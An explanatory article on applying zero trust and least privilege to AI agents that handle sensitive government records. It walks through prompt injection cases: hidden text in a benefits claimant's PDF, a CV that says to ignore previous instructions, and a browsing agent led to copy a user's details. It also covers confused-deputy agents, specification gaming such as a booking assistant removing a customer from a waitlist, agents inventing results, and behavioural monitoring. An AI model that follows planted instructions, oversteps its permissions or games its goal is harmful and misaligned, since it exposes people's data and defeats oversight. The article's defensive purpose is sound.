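# Zero trust and least privilege for AI systems that handle sensitive government data

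## What do zero trust and least privilege mean, and what are they protecting?

Zero trust is a security design that checks every request for access, regardless of where on the network it comes from or whether access was approved before. Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Engineers developed both principles for people, laptops and ordinary software. Government agencies are now connecting AI systems to their records, so the principles have to cover a new kind of user.

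In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They call strict least privilege critical for AI systems that act on their own, and advise organisations to use such systems only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A government agency that lets one work on medical evidence or tax records has gone beyond that advice, so it relies more heavily on its access rules to protect the data.

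### Least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Least privilege was one of eight design principles in the paper, a tutorial on protecting data in shared computers. The list grew out of a shorter one that Saltzer had drawn up a year earlier from Multics, an early multi-user system.

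Their argument covers accidents as well as attacks, because a program with few privileges can do only limited damage. Fewer privileges also mean fewer ways for powerful programs to interfere with one another, and fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. In one of their examples, an airline reservation clerk can book or cancel a seat for any passenger whose name the clerk supplies, but cannot print the list of reservations. The clerk can do the whole job without the list, and the airline withholds it so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

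Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering an earlier approval, because the system may keep acting on it after someone has withdrawn the permission. Zero trust is largely complete mediation applied to an organisation's whole network.

### From the perimeter to zero trust

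For decades organisations mostly defended the edge of the network. A firewall separated the internal network from the internet, and staff who logged in could reach a broad collection of files and services. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), also known as SP 800-207 and the standard reference on the subject from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes why this stopped working. An intruder who gets past the edge can move from machine to machine with little to stop them, and this "lateral movement" has been one of the biggest security problems for US federal agencies. The edge also became hard to define as staff worked from home, brought their own phones and used cloud services hosted outside the agency's buildings.

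The idea of zero trust predates the term, which John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, popularised in 2010. The US Department of Defense had already published a plan to secure individual transactions instead of the network boundary, and from 2004 an industry group, the Jericho Forum, publicised the case against relying on that boundary. In 2009, attackers based in China stole some of Google's intellectual property in a series of intrusions known as Operation Aurora. Google responded by building an internal system that judged users and devices by their credentials, regardless of where they connected from.

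Governments adopted zero trust later. In 2020, a hacking campaign that investigators linked to Russia reached several US federal departments, partly through a compromised product from the software supplier SolarWinds. The campaign ran for at least eight months. The following year, the president ordered federal agencies to adopt zero trust, but by August 2026 the plans of 17 out of 22 agencies still fell short of federal guidance, according to *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

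Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege access decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Least privilege, which is part of this definition, determines how much access a request may get. Zero trust also assumes that an attacker is already on the network, so being on the network is not evidence that a request can be trusted.

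Airport security illustrates the idea behind zero trust. Passengers pass one checkpoint, and afterwards everyone in the departure area is treated as safe. That area is an "implicit trust zone", and a network protected only at its perimeter is one large zone of this kind. Zero trust shrinks the zone by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to what it guards, which in an airport would ideally be the door of each aircraft.

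Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets. In plain words:

1. Every source of data and every computing service counts as a resource that needs protection.
2. The organisation secures all communication, and a request from a desk at headquarters has to meet the same requirements as one from a café.
3. A requester gets access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs. Access to one resource does not carry over to another.
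4. Access depends on a policy that takes in current facts: who is asking, with what software and device, at what time, and whether the behaviour looks normal.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of its devices, and it may refuse all connections from one that has a known weakness.
6. Checks of identity and permission come before access and recur during use, for instance after a time limit or when something unusual happens.
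7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

The tenets are an ideal, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation may not manage all of them in pure form. The definition requires a decision on each *request*, but the third tenet grants access by *session* and allows the check on the requester to have happened "sometime recently". The difference is small for a person who opens a few files in a morning but large for software that makes hundreds of requests in a few minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit a stale approval if a system checks permissions only at start-up.

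### One request, step by step

Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency wants to open a claimant's file from an agency laptop. Three components handle the request. The policy engine decides whether to allow it, and the policy administrator carries out the decision. Together, these two form the policy decision point. The third component, the policy enforcement point, sits in the path of the request and lets it through or blocks it. In the version Rose and colleagues describe, the enforcement point is split between a small program on the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database, and the database communicates only with that gateway.

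The program on the laptop intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine then runs what the document calls a trust algorithm over several inputs:

- the request itself, with details of the software that made it
- the caseworker's identity, attributes and privileges
- the known condition of the laptop
- the minimum requirements for this database, such as a second login factor
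- current intelligence about attacks

The organisation may set how much each input counts. The engine records its decision. If it approves the request, the administrator sends the laptop and the gateway what they need to connect, such as a network address and a session key, and encrypted data starts to flow. These instructions travel on a separate channel from the data. The connection closes when the work ends, or earlier if the session times out or the caseworker fails a repeat identity check. If the laptop had lacked a security patch, the engine could have refused the request.

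Governments have many old databases, which often cannot work with a gateway of their own. An agency can instead place one gateway at the boundary of an enclave, a separate part of the network with its own access rules and controlled entrances and exits. This gives coarser control, since people inside the enclave may see resources they have no right to use. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes working example designs that agencies can copy, from a project with 24 collaborators.

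In every version, the gateway controls only whether the caseworker can open the file. Once the file is open on the laptop, no step in this sequence controls what the caseworker copies, pastes or forwards.

### Roles, attributes and capabilities

The policy engine needs rules, and there are three common ways to write them.

Role-based access control grants permissions by job. For example, every fraud investigator may open the fraud database. Attribute-based access control checks facts about the person, the device, the data and the time of the request. A caseworker might be allowed to open a file if it belongs to her region, her laptop is up to date and it is a working day. Capability-based access control uses a token that carries the permission. One token might let any program that presents it read case file 4417 until five o'clock.

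Roles are easy to administer but tend to grant too much access, because everyone with the job title gets whatever any of them might need. Rose and colleagues advise agencies to assign privileges individually and not merely because someone fits a role. Attributes allow much finer rules, but those rules depend on accurate records. If nobody updates the field for a caseworker's region, the engine will keep approving the wrong requests.

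Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that the system accepts as proof of permission. They contrast it with an access control list, which is attached to an object and names everyone who may use it. Capabilities suit delegation because one program can give another the right to read a single file and nothing else. However, anyone who steals a capability can use it unless the system ties it to its proper holder or makes it expire quickly.

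### Language models, retrieval, agents and tool calls

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The text it is given at any moment is its context. Retrieval means fetching documents from a store and adding them to the context, so the model can draw on an agency's own files as well as its training. An agent is a language model connected to tools, data and memory so that it can take actions as well as write text. A tool call is an agent's request to run a function outside the model, such as reading a file or sending an email. Some agents can also create other agents to handle parts of a task.

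The model only produces text. When that text takes the form of a tool call, ordinary software around the model runs the function and puts the result back into the context. This software is an obvious place for a policy enforcement point, provided the agent has no other route to the tool. A check there blocks any call the rules forbid, regardless of why the model made it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners observe that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. One of their examples is a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) extends zero trust to AI, so that "no user, device, model, or automated agent" is trusted by default. It proposes that organisations continuously verify an agent's identity, grant access only when the agent needs it, check the environment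 it runs in and validate every action. The essay is a consultation paper, and in May 2026 NIST was still asking practitioners how much of this to include in its guidance on AI and cyber security.

### What governments hold

Personal records, such as addresses, bank details, medical evidence and immigration histories, are the largest class of sensitive government data. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids a federal agency to disclose such a record without the person's written consent. One exception covers the agency's own staff, but only those who need the record to do their duties. This exception put least privilege into law a year before Saltzer and Schroeder's paper was published. European and British data protection law similarly requires organisations to collect and use no more personal data than they need for their purpose.

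Controlled unclassified information is an American category for material that is not secret but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. A 2010 executive order created it to replace the inconsistent markings that different agencies had invented. It includes tax data, some law-enforcement files, export-controlled technical data, and many of the personal records just described. Much of the paperwork that an agency would like an AI system to summarise falls into this category.

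Classified information is material whose release would damage national security. The United States has three levels, based on the harm officials expect from disclosure: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Britain uses Secret and Top Secret above a broad category called Official. A clearance sets the highest level a person may see, but they must also have a need to know, meaning that their current work requires the particular document. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on one country is not entitled to the Top Secret files on another. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the military need-to-know rule as an example of least privilege.

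Under US rules, a compilation of unclassified items can itself be classified if it reveals something that the items do not reveal separately, which is also a problem for any system that combines sources. ADEPT, an early system that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, tracked the classification of every input to a file and labeled the output with the highest level it had met. A label is a machine-readable mark on data that states its sensitivity, its source or who may receive it. Labels like ADEPT's work well for carrying a classification from inputs to output, but they would miss a secret that emerges only from the combination.

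### Three kinds of harmful or illegal content

Access rules control who may reach a resource but do much less to control what it contains. The gateway will let an authorized caseworker open a file even if it contains malware. Controls on content therefore have to start from why a given item is a problem, and there are three quite different reasons it might be.

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example of material that is illegal to hold in most of the world. Police and courts handle it under narrow legal exceptions, but an ordinary agency cannot solve the problem by labelling an image and restricting access to it, because the stored copy is itself the offence or evidence of one. Automatic backups and search indexes also create more copies.

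Other material is lawful in one place and forbidden in another. A Secret report is allowed on a Secret network, but putting it on an unclassified one is spillage, the arrival of data on a system not approved to hold it. US law can treat showing export-controlled technical data to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the same engineering drawing may be lawful on one server and unlawful on another whose administrators include foreign nationals. Because the file is identical in both places, a scanner cannot determine whether it is allowed from its content alone, without information about where the file is and who can reach it there.

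Other content is harmful because of what it can do. Malware does damage when a machine runs it, and detailed instructions for making a weapon do damage when someone uses them. In prompt injection, the damage occurs when a model follows instructions planted in the material it reads. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a phishing email whose hidden text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Possessing harmful material of this kind is often lawful and sometimes necessary, since security teams have to keep malware samples and weapons inspectors have to read about weapons. The useful controls limit what can run the material, what can act on it and who receives it.

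One document can fall under more than one of these headings. For example, a classified weapon design on an unclassified server is both spillage and dangerous in effect, and the agency has to deal with both problems.

### A benefits agency's assistant

A hypothetical benefits agency has an AI assistant, an agent that reads the evidence claimants upload (such as payslips and doctors' letters), looks up case files, and sends letters about claims. These tasks correspond to the three points at which an agency can control content: upload, when content enters the AI system; processing, when the system reads or transforms it; and export, when it leaves.

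In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed government social service systems among those that needed protection, and such systems are still targets. In late November 2026, a cyber-attack knocked out parts of the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays universal credit and pensions. Claimants were still locked out on the fourth day, according to Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), a summary of reporting in the Guardian. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that there was no evidence so far of stolen personal data. He also said that AI had enabled the attack, as Constantin reports in *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (2026). His evidence was the speed and nature of the activity, which is suggestive at best, and investigators had not said who was responsible. His claim concerns attackers' use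 of AI, but an AI assistant inside the department would also give attackers another way in.

Zero trust does not fit the claimants well. Rose and colleagues exclude anonymous members of the public from their tenets because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on them, and say only that some of the policies may extend to registered customers. The agency can ask a claimant to log in, but it cannot inspect the claimant's phone for malware or insist on a patched laptop. Its job also requires it to accept documents from people it knows little about.

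Suppose the agency builds the assistant the quick way, running it inside the agency's network under a single service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. To avoid complaints about missing permissions, the administrators let that account read every case file and send a letter to any address. They check its permissions only once, on the day they switch the assistant on. When a claimant later uploads a PDF, its text enters the context of a model that can open anyone's file and write to anyone.

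## Why do AI systems strain access rules built for people?

Suppose the claimant's PDF includes a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to look up a named woman's file and send a letter with her current address to a mailbox in another town. The model processes this line along with the payslip figures around it and makes two tool calls, one to open the file and one to send the letter. Both succeed. Rechecking the assistant's permissions on each call would not stop either one, because the service account is genuine and the administrators authorized it to do both.

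Access control verifies who is requesting access and whether they are allowed to have it. This is mostly enough for human staff, because a caseworker is unlikely to follow a strange instruction in a claimant's letter and can lose their job for misusing files. An AI agent can pass every identity check and still misuse its authorized access, either because it followed instructions in something it read or because it misunderstood its task.

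### How planted text becomes an instruction

The hidden line in the claimant's PDF is a prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. This is "indirect" prompt injection because the candidate has no login and never uses the recruiter's system.

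David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 because security professionals kept mistaking the problem for an older one, SQL injection. For nearly 30 years, attackers have typed fragments of SQL, a language for querying databases, into the boxes on web pages, and badly built sites have run those fragments as commands. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

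Language models have no fixed boundary between instructions and data. The developer's instructions and the data, such as a candidate's CV, reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts which token is likely to come next. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to favour their instructions or by marking which passages are data, but neither method creates such a boundary. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never go away in the way SQL injection largely has.

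A ban on following anything in a document would also block useful behaviour. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that a user has asked to summarise one entry in a software project's issue list. The agent finds that the entry depends on another and summarises both, as the user would want. Similarly, a doctor's letter that mentions an earlier report should lead the benefits assistant to look for that report. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such behaviour from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but they note that current agents have trouble establishing an instruction's source. They add that a model could refuse every planted order and still go wrong. For instance, misleading examples in a tool's description can lead it to fill in the wrong details on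 a call it was already going to make.

Prompt injection attacks on the best models now fail most of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, the later Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and in a more general test attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. But *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents could still break models that human testers had nearly given up on, and that more capable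 attackers did better.

A low success rate offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance, someone who uploaded 200 documents would expect to succeed about once. Success rates also depend heavily on the model. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks hidden in synthetic compliance paperwork, which is close to what a procurement office handles. These attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.7% against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model of the kind an agency might run on its own servers to keep its data in house. *INFUSE* (2026), a broader benchmark, found an average success rate of 19.6% of attacked runs across model families. The tests use different attacks and definitions of success, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

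### The confused deputy

Part of the problem is that an AI system can become a confused deputy, a term security engineers used before language models existed. A confused deputy is a program with high access that someone with less access induces to use that access on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a simple example in their May 2026 guidance. An organisation lets an agent install software patches and gives it broad write access to the files on company devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, and nobody checks whether the insider's permissions do.

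In their longer scenario, an organisation has a procurement agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it evaluates those permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents start to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and stop checking its actions.

An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that the organisation had rated low-risk. Through that tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent modifies contracts and approves payments, actions an ordinary user could not take. No alert sounds, and the audit logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do, which delays discovery of the attack.

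The organisation's mistake about the tool is easy to make. The tool was low-risk judged by its own permissions, so a review that looked at each component separately would have passed it. The danger came from the output it could send to the agent. The logs had a similar gap, because they recorded which identity acted but not whose purpose the action served.

Tighter permissions would have limited the damage here, since an agent that approves payments has no obvious need to rewrite contracts. But permissions can only be tightened so far, because something has to approve the payments, and an agent that can do nothing else can still approve the wrong one.

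A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as by making it check the authority of whoever sent the request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because the risk remains whatever the developer does. The resulting advice is to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Operator, a web-browsing agent from OpenAI. A user asked it to look into an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a link planted there took it to the attacker's page. The agent then followed the attacker's instructions to open the settings page of another site, where the user was already logged in. It copied the user's personal details and pasted them into a text box on the attacker's page. The user was allowed to take each of these steps, so the other site had no reason to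 block the agent.

The Operator attack is one of 11 cases in their paper. They class six as breaches of least privilege, but all 11 as failures of secure information flow, meaning that data or instructions passed between places that the system should have kept apart. They chose the cases to show a variety of weaknesses, so the split is weak evidence of how common each kind is. The split does show that an agent can do serious harm without more access than its task called for.

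### Harm without an attacker

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. Nobody had planted text to manipulate the assistant, but it made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

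The directorate calls this specification gaming, where an agent achieves its stated goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the person meant. In another example from the May guidance, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, a benefits assistant told to reduce the number of open claims could start marking slow ones as withdrawn, using a permission it needs for claims that really have been withdrawn.

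The directorate did not establish whether the assistant was permitted to edit the waiting list or exploited a flaw in the software. If the gym's system let any customer remove another, the access rules were too loose, and a person could have done the same, though few would have tried. Rules for human users can often be somewhat loose because embarrassment and fear of consequences deter misuse, but these may not deter an agent looking for the shortest way to a booking. If the assistant exploited a flaw, the gym has an ordinary software bug to fix, but a customer's well-meant request was enough to trigger it. The directorate warns online services that agents may find such weaknesses quickly and at scale.

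### Writing the rules before anyone knows the task

A phone app does a fixed set of things. Its developer can list the permissions it needs, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them all. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such code to examine, because it works out what to do only after a user has described a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the same request can produce different actions on different occasions, and that agents may combine tools in sequences nobody anticipated. Testing before deployment therefore shows an agency only some of what an agent may do.

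Least privilege for a single task can be precise. In one of Christodorescu and colleagues' examples, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is finished. The only access the agent needs on the site is to reach that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. Wiping the agent's context and setting new permissions would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the agent keeps its context, the new permissions have to be set when that context already contains text from strangers.

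A single permission check at start-up works poorly for AI agents. The May guidance describes a customer-support agent that receives broad access when it starts and keeps relying on those remembered approvals. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, uses the agent to reach account-management functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder worried about remembered approvals because someone might have withdrawn the permission since. An agent's approval can become unsafe even if no permission changes, because one new document in the context may be enough to change what the agent is trying to do.

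It is also unclear who should write the rules. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that often no developer sets an agent's access policy, which leaves the decision to a user who may know nothing about security. They quote OpenAI's advice to users to "enable only the connectors needed for the current task", connectors being links to services such as email. Users who follow this advice are applying least privilege manually, and they have to predict correctly what the task will need. Asking them to confirm each step instead requires patience as well as expertise. A government department is better placed than a home user because its administrators can impose rules that staff cannot override, but they have to write those rules without knowing what caseworkers will ask the agent to do.

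### Agents that trust other agents

Agents that share a job tend to treat what the others send as reliable, and an attacker who controls one agent has a way into any other that fully trusts it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also describe how the problem can start with a malfunction. In their scenario, separate agents plan a task, retrieve documents for it and carry it out. A small flaw makes them keep replanning and handing each other vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some steps fail, an agent invents the missing results, and the agents downstream accept them as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, whose instructions spread to another agent and reach sensitive stored data.

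Zero trust deals with part of this by making agents prove their identity to one another. This proof shows that a message came from the retrieval agent, but not whether that agent had just read a poisoned document.

Long chains of agents also make it harder to assign responsibility. If several agents each contribute a small decision to an erroneous payment, and each keeps its own partial log, investigators may be unable to tell which one caused the error. This is a particular problem for a benefits agency, which must be able to explain why it stopped someone's payments.

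### Does AI need its own security discipline?

The five countries' agencies want organisations to deal with AI inside their existing security frameworks. The agencies call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" because they run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats. Organisations can therefore use methods they already know, such as identity management, overlapping layers of defence and incident response. The procurement scenario supports the agencies' case quite well. It involves excessive access, a badly protected component and permissions that nobody revisited, all familiar failings that an auditor with no experience of language models could have found.

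Christodorescu and colleagues reply, in effect, that agents break the assumptions behind those methods. Security engineers try to build on a small core of components that an attacker cannot influence and that behave the same way every time, such as a processor that will not run anything stored in memory marked as data. In many agents, the model itself is part of that core. If a model refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the other 1%, and nobody can prove in advance that the model will always refuse.

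The remaining assumptions are that someone can write the policy beforehand, that instructions stay separate from data, and that there is a clear place to enforce the rules. The last assumption holds reasonably well for an agent whose tools have definite meanings, such as "send letter". It fails for an agent that works a computer by clicking and typing, because a rule about individual clicks cannot distinguish approving a claim from closing a window.

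The agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always suit autonomous agents, and that security tools and standards for agents are immature. The researchers conclude that traditional principles still apply and can stop many attacks. Both groups want firm controls outside the model and consider least privilege necessary. The agencies recommend a central policy decision point that verifies identity and permission on every request, while Christodorescu and colleagues want fixed, predictable rules at several layers of the system. An agency starting today would build much the same system under either view.

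The agencies and the researchers disagree about the risk that remains once all this is in place. The agencies expect security practices, evaluation methods and standards to mature, and advise caution until they do. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to prove a system secure when it depends on an unpredictable component. On prompt injection, the evidence so far favours the researchers, because capable attackers still get through even though attack success rates against the best models have fallen a long way.

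Five months before the May guidance, which his agency co-wrote, David C took a position close to the researchers' view, advising that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. That advice casts doubt on whether the benefits agency should let a model that reads claimants' uploads open other people's files at all.

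## How is an agent given an identity and only the permissions its task needs?

The quick design gives the agency's assistant the same broad permissions for every task, so it can open everyone's files. A safer design grants access one task at a time. When a caseworker asks the assistant to deal with new evidence on one claim, the agency's systems start a fresh copy of it, give that copy access to the claim and little else, and withdraw the access when the task ends.

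Few organisations limit human staff to the permissions each task needs, because an administrator would have to change each person's permissions several times a day. Software can make these changes in a fraction of a second, but to make them safely, the agency has to know which program is requesting access, on whose behalf and for what task.

### An identity separate from the user's

The easiest way to give an agent access is to lend it a person's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments and talks with industry, describes this as a common but bad pattern. If a caseworker gives an AI assistant her password, the logs record the files it opens as opened by her, and an auditor cannot tell which of them opened a file. Running the assistant on her laptop under her account has the same effect, and also lets the assistant reach everything she can.

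Another shortcut is an API key, a string of characters that a program sends to a service to gain access. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, and it typically gives access to the whole service. Developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. Logs can then record which copy of the assistant opened a file and which caseworker it was working for. Surace, a commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech, would also give every agent a human owner who approves the systems it can access and the risks it may take. An owner matters most for jobs that run overnight, when no caseworker is there to take responsibility for them.

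An agent's identity usually rests on a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent keeps the private key, and a certificate links the matching public key to the agent's name. To prove its identity, the agent signs a new piece of data with the private key, and the other side checks the signature against the certificate. The private key never travels over the network, so an eavesdropper learns nothing they could use to pose as the agent later.

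### Checking which program is running

Before the agency issues a certificate in the assistant's name, it has to check that the program asking for one is the assistant. If the program proved this with a password stored alongside it, that password could leak just as the API key did.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) defines a way to issue cryptographic identities to running programs, called workloads. SPIRE is software that implements it. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

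An administrator first registers facts about the assistant, such as which software package it runs from and which system account it uses. When a program requests an identity, a SPIRE service on the same machine gets these facts from the operating system and compares them with the register, a check called attestation. If they match, the program receives a short-lived certificate, which SPIRE renews while the program runs. The program needs no secret in advance because SPIRE identifies it from the operating system's information.

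This kind of attestation works well for ordinary software, whose code largely determines what it does. An agent's code does not change when the model reads a PDF containing malicious instructions, so a hijacked agent still passes the check. If an outside company hosts the model, a check on the agency's own machine does not cover the model.

### Checking how the agent behaves

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) applies attestation to an agent's behaviour. Its system, AEGIS, is for research supercomputers, where an agent inherits all of its user's access and many users share the same storage. The agent also stays in encrypted contact with its model's host, so stolen data can leave inside requests that look normal.

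Before a job starts, AEGIS compiles a profile of which folders the agent may read, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may run and how much data it may send. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so an attacker cannot swap in a more permissive one. The user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model draft one from the task description. For high-stakes uses, Li and colleagues want a person to review the result.

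During the job, a monitor in the core of the operating system records each time the agent opens a file, reads or writes data, connects to the network or starts a program. Once a second it sends a signed record to a central verifier, which compares the record with the profile. The verifier also checks for activity that spans agents, such as one agent writing to a folder that another then reads. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, cuts it off from shared storage, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

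Li and colleagues built four kinds of attack to test AEGIS. They hid instructions in shared data files, left them in a temporary folder used by other people's jobs, compromised one of the agent's tools, and had several agents cooperate to move data out. AEGIS caught every kind in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. The delay was that long because each attack began midway through the one-second reporting interval. Six harmless workflows, totaling 42 actions, set off no alarms. On recordings of the same attacks, a network leak scanner, a file-access audit and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four, and a monitor that judged each agent separately caught none.

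The results are good, but the test was small, and the same team built the attacks and the defence. When Li and colleagues switched off any one of four specialised checks in a controlled version of the test, one attack got through. A new kind of attack that no check was written for might get through too.

Typically, between 50 and 519 bytes of data left before AEGIS detected the theft. That loss is trivial for a laboratory protecting a genomics dataset, but a woman's name and new address fit into 68 bytes, so detection after half a second would be too late for the benefits agency. The agency needs a check that can refuse each tool call before it runs.

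### Acting on a caseworker's behalf

The agency also has to give the assistant some of the caseworker's authority. This is called delegation, and the usual standard for it is OAuth 2.0, which lets a program use part of a person's access without receiving the person's password.

The caseworker logs in to an authorization server run by the agency, and the server issues the assistant an access token. The token is signed data that can include the caseworker's identity, the assistant's identity, the service that may accept it, the actions it covers and the time it expires. The assistant sends the token with each request to the case-file service, which checks the signature and the contents before returning a file. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, mainly uses OAuth to authorize access.

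OAuth has some weaknesses when an agent holds the token. A basic token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a private key, so a thief would have to steal the key as well. A token's permissions, or scopes, also tend to be broad. A scope might let an agent read any case file when its task involves only one. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can specify details such as a single case number.

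If the assistant hands work to a second agent that formats letters and gives it its own token, the second agent can do everything the assistant could. A specification called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry the original authority along a chain of agents and help ensure that it shrinks at each step. NIST treats the specification as work in progress, but says that organisations can already use short-lived tokens that grant few permissions and work with only one service. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

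Agents used by members of the public are harder to identify than those used by staff. A claimant may have their own AI agent log in with the claimant's password and fill in the agency's forms. The agency cannot easily distinguish that agent from the claimant, and it has little or no control over how the agent identifies itself. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is looking at credentials that link an agent to a person, but the work is at an early stage.

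### The intersection rule

Once the agency knows the user, the agent and the job, it can work out what the agent may do. An action should go ahead only if it is on three lists at once:

effective permission = (what the user may do) ∩ (what the agent may do) ∩ (what the task needs)

The symbol ∩ means intersection, the items that all the lists share. Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to check a payslip that a claimant uploaded for claim 4417, update the file and write to the claimant about the result. The agency allows the assistant to read files and write to claimants at their recorded addresses, but never to change a record.

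| Action | Caseworker may | Assistant may | Task needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read case file 4417 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read another file in her region | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Read a file from another region | No | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Send a letter to the address on file 4417 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Send a letter to an address not on any file | Yes | No | No | Blocked |
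| Enter the new income on file 4417 | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked, so the caseworker does it |

Under these rules, both calls prompted by the hidden line in the claimant's PDF fail, even if that line fully controls the model's output. The model cannot open the named woman's file because the task does not need it, and it cannot send a letter to a mailbox in another town because that address is not on file 4417.

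Each list prevents a different failure. Checking the user's permissions prevents the confused deputy problem. The insider who had a patching agent delete firewall logs wasn't allowed to delete them himself, so with this check the agent would have refused. The agent's own limits protect the agency when the user has broad access, such as when a senior manager who can open everything asks the assistant for help. Limiting access to what the task needs keeps the agent out of other files, even those that both it and its user could normally open.

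The rule does not protect the claim being processed. The claimant could still hide a line that leads the assistant to misread the payslip and write a letter based on the wrong figure. This is one reason to have the caseworker enter the income herself, but that helps only if she looks at the payslip.

The list of what the task needs has to come from a source that the planted text cannot influence. If the assistant described its own task after reading the PDF, the person who wrote the PDF could in effect choose the assistant's permissions. A benefits agency can avoid this quite simply, because most jobs start from a case that is already open on somebody's screen, and ordinary software can copy the case number into the token.

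A gateway then has to apply the rule to every call, checking the file and address in the call as well as the tool. A token alone is not quite enough, because it records a past approval and stays valid until it expires, even if the caseworker changes teams. The gateway can instead query the policy decision point on each call, and a standard called AuthZEN defines how the two communicate. If the assistant starts another agent, that agent should receive at most the permissions the assistant has for the job, and usually fewer.

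The agent's permissions should end when the letter has gone out and the job is done. The token expires, the agency deletes the certificate, and the next job starts with no permissions. A short lifetime also limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential.

### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

The assistant's tools need secrets, such as the password to the case database. A model can repeat anything in its context, so anyone who can plant a convincing instruction can get a password placed there. A separate program can hold the password and make the connection, which lets the model request a file without having the password in its context.

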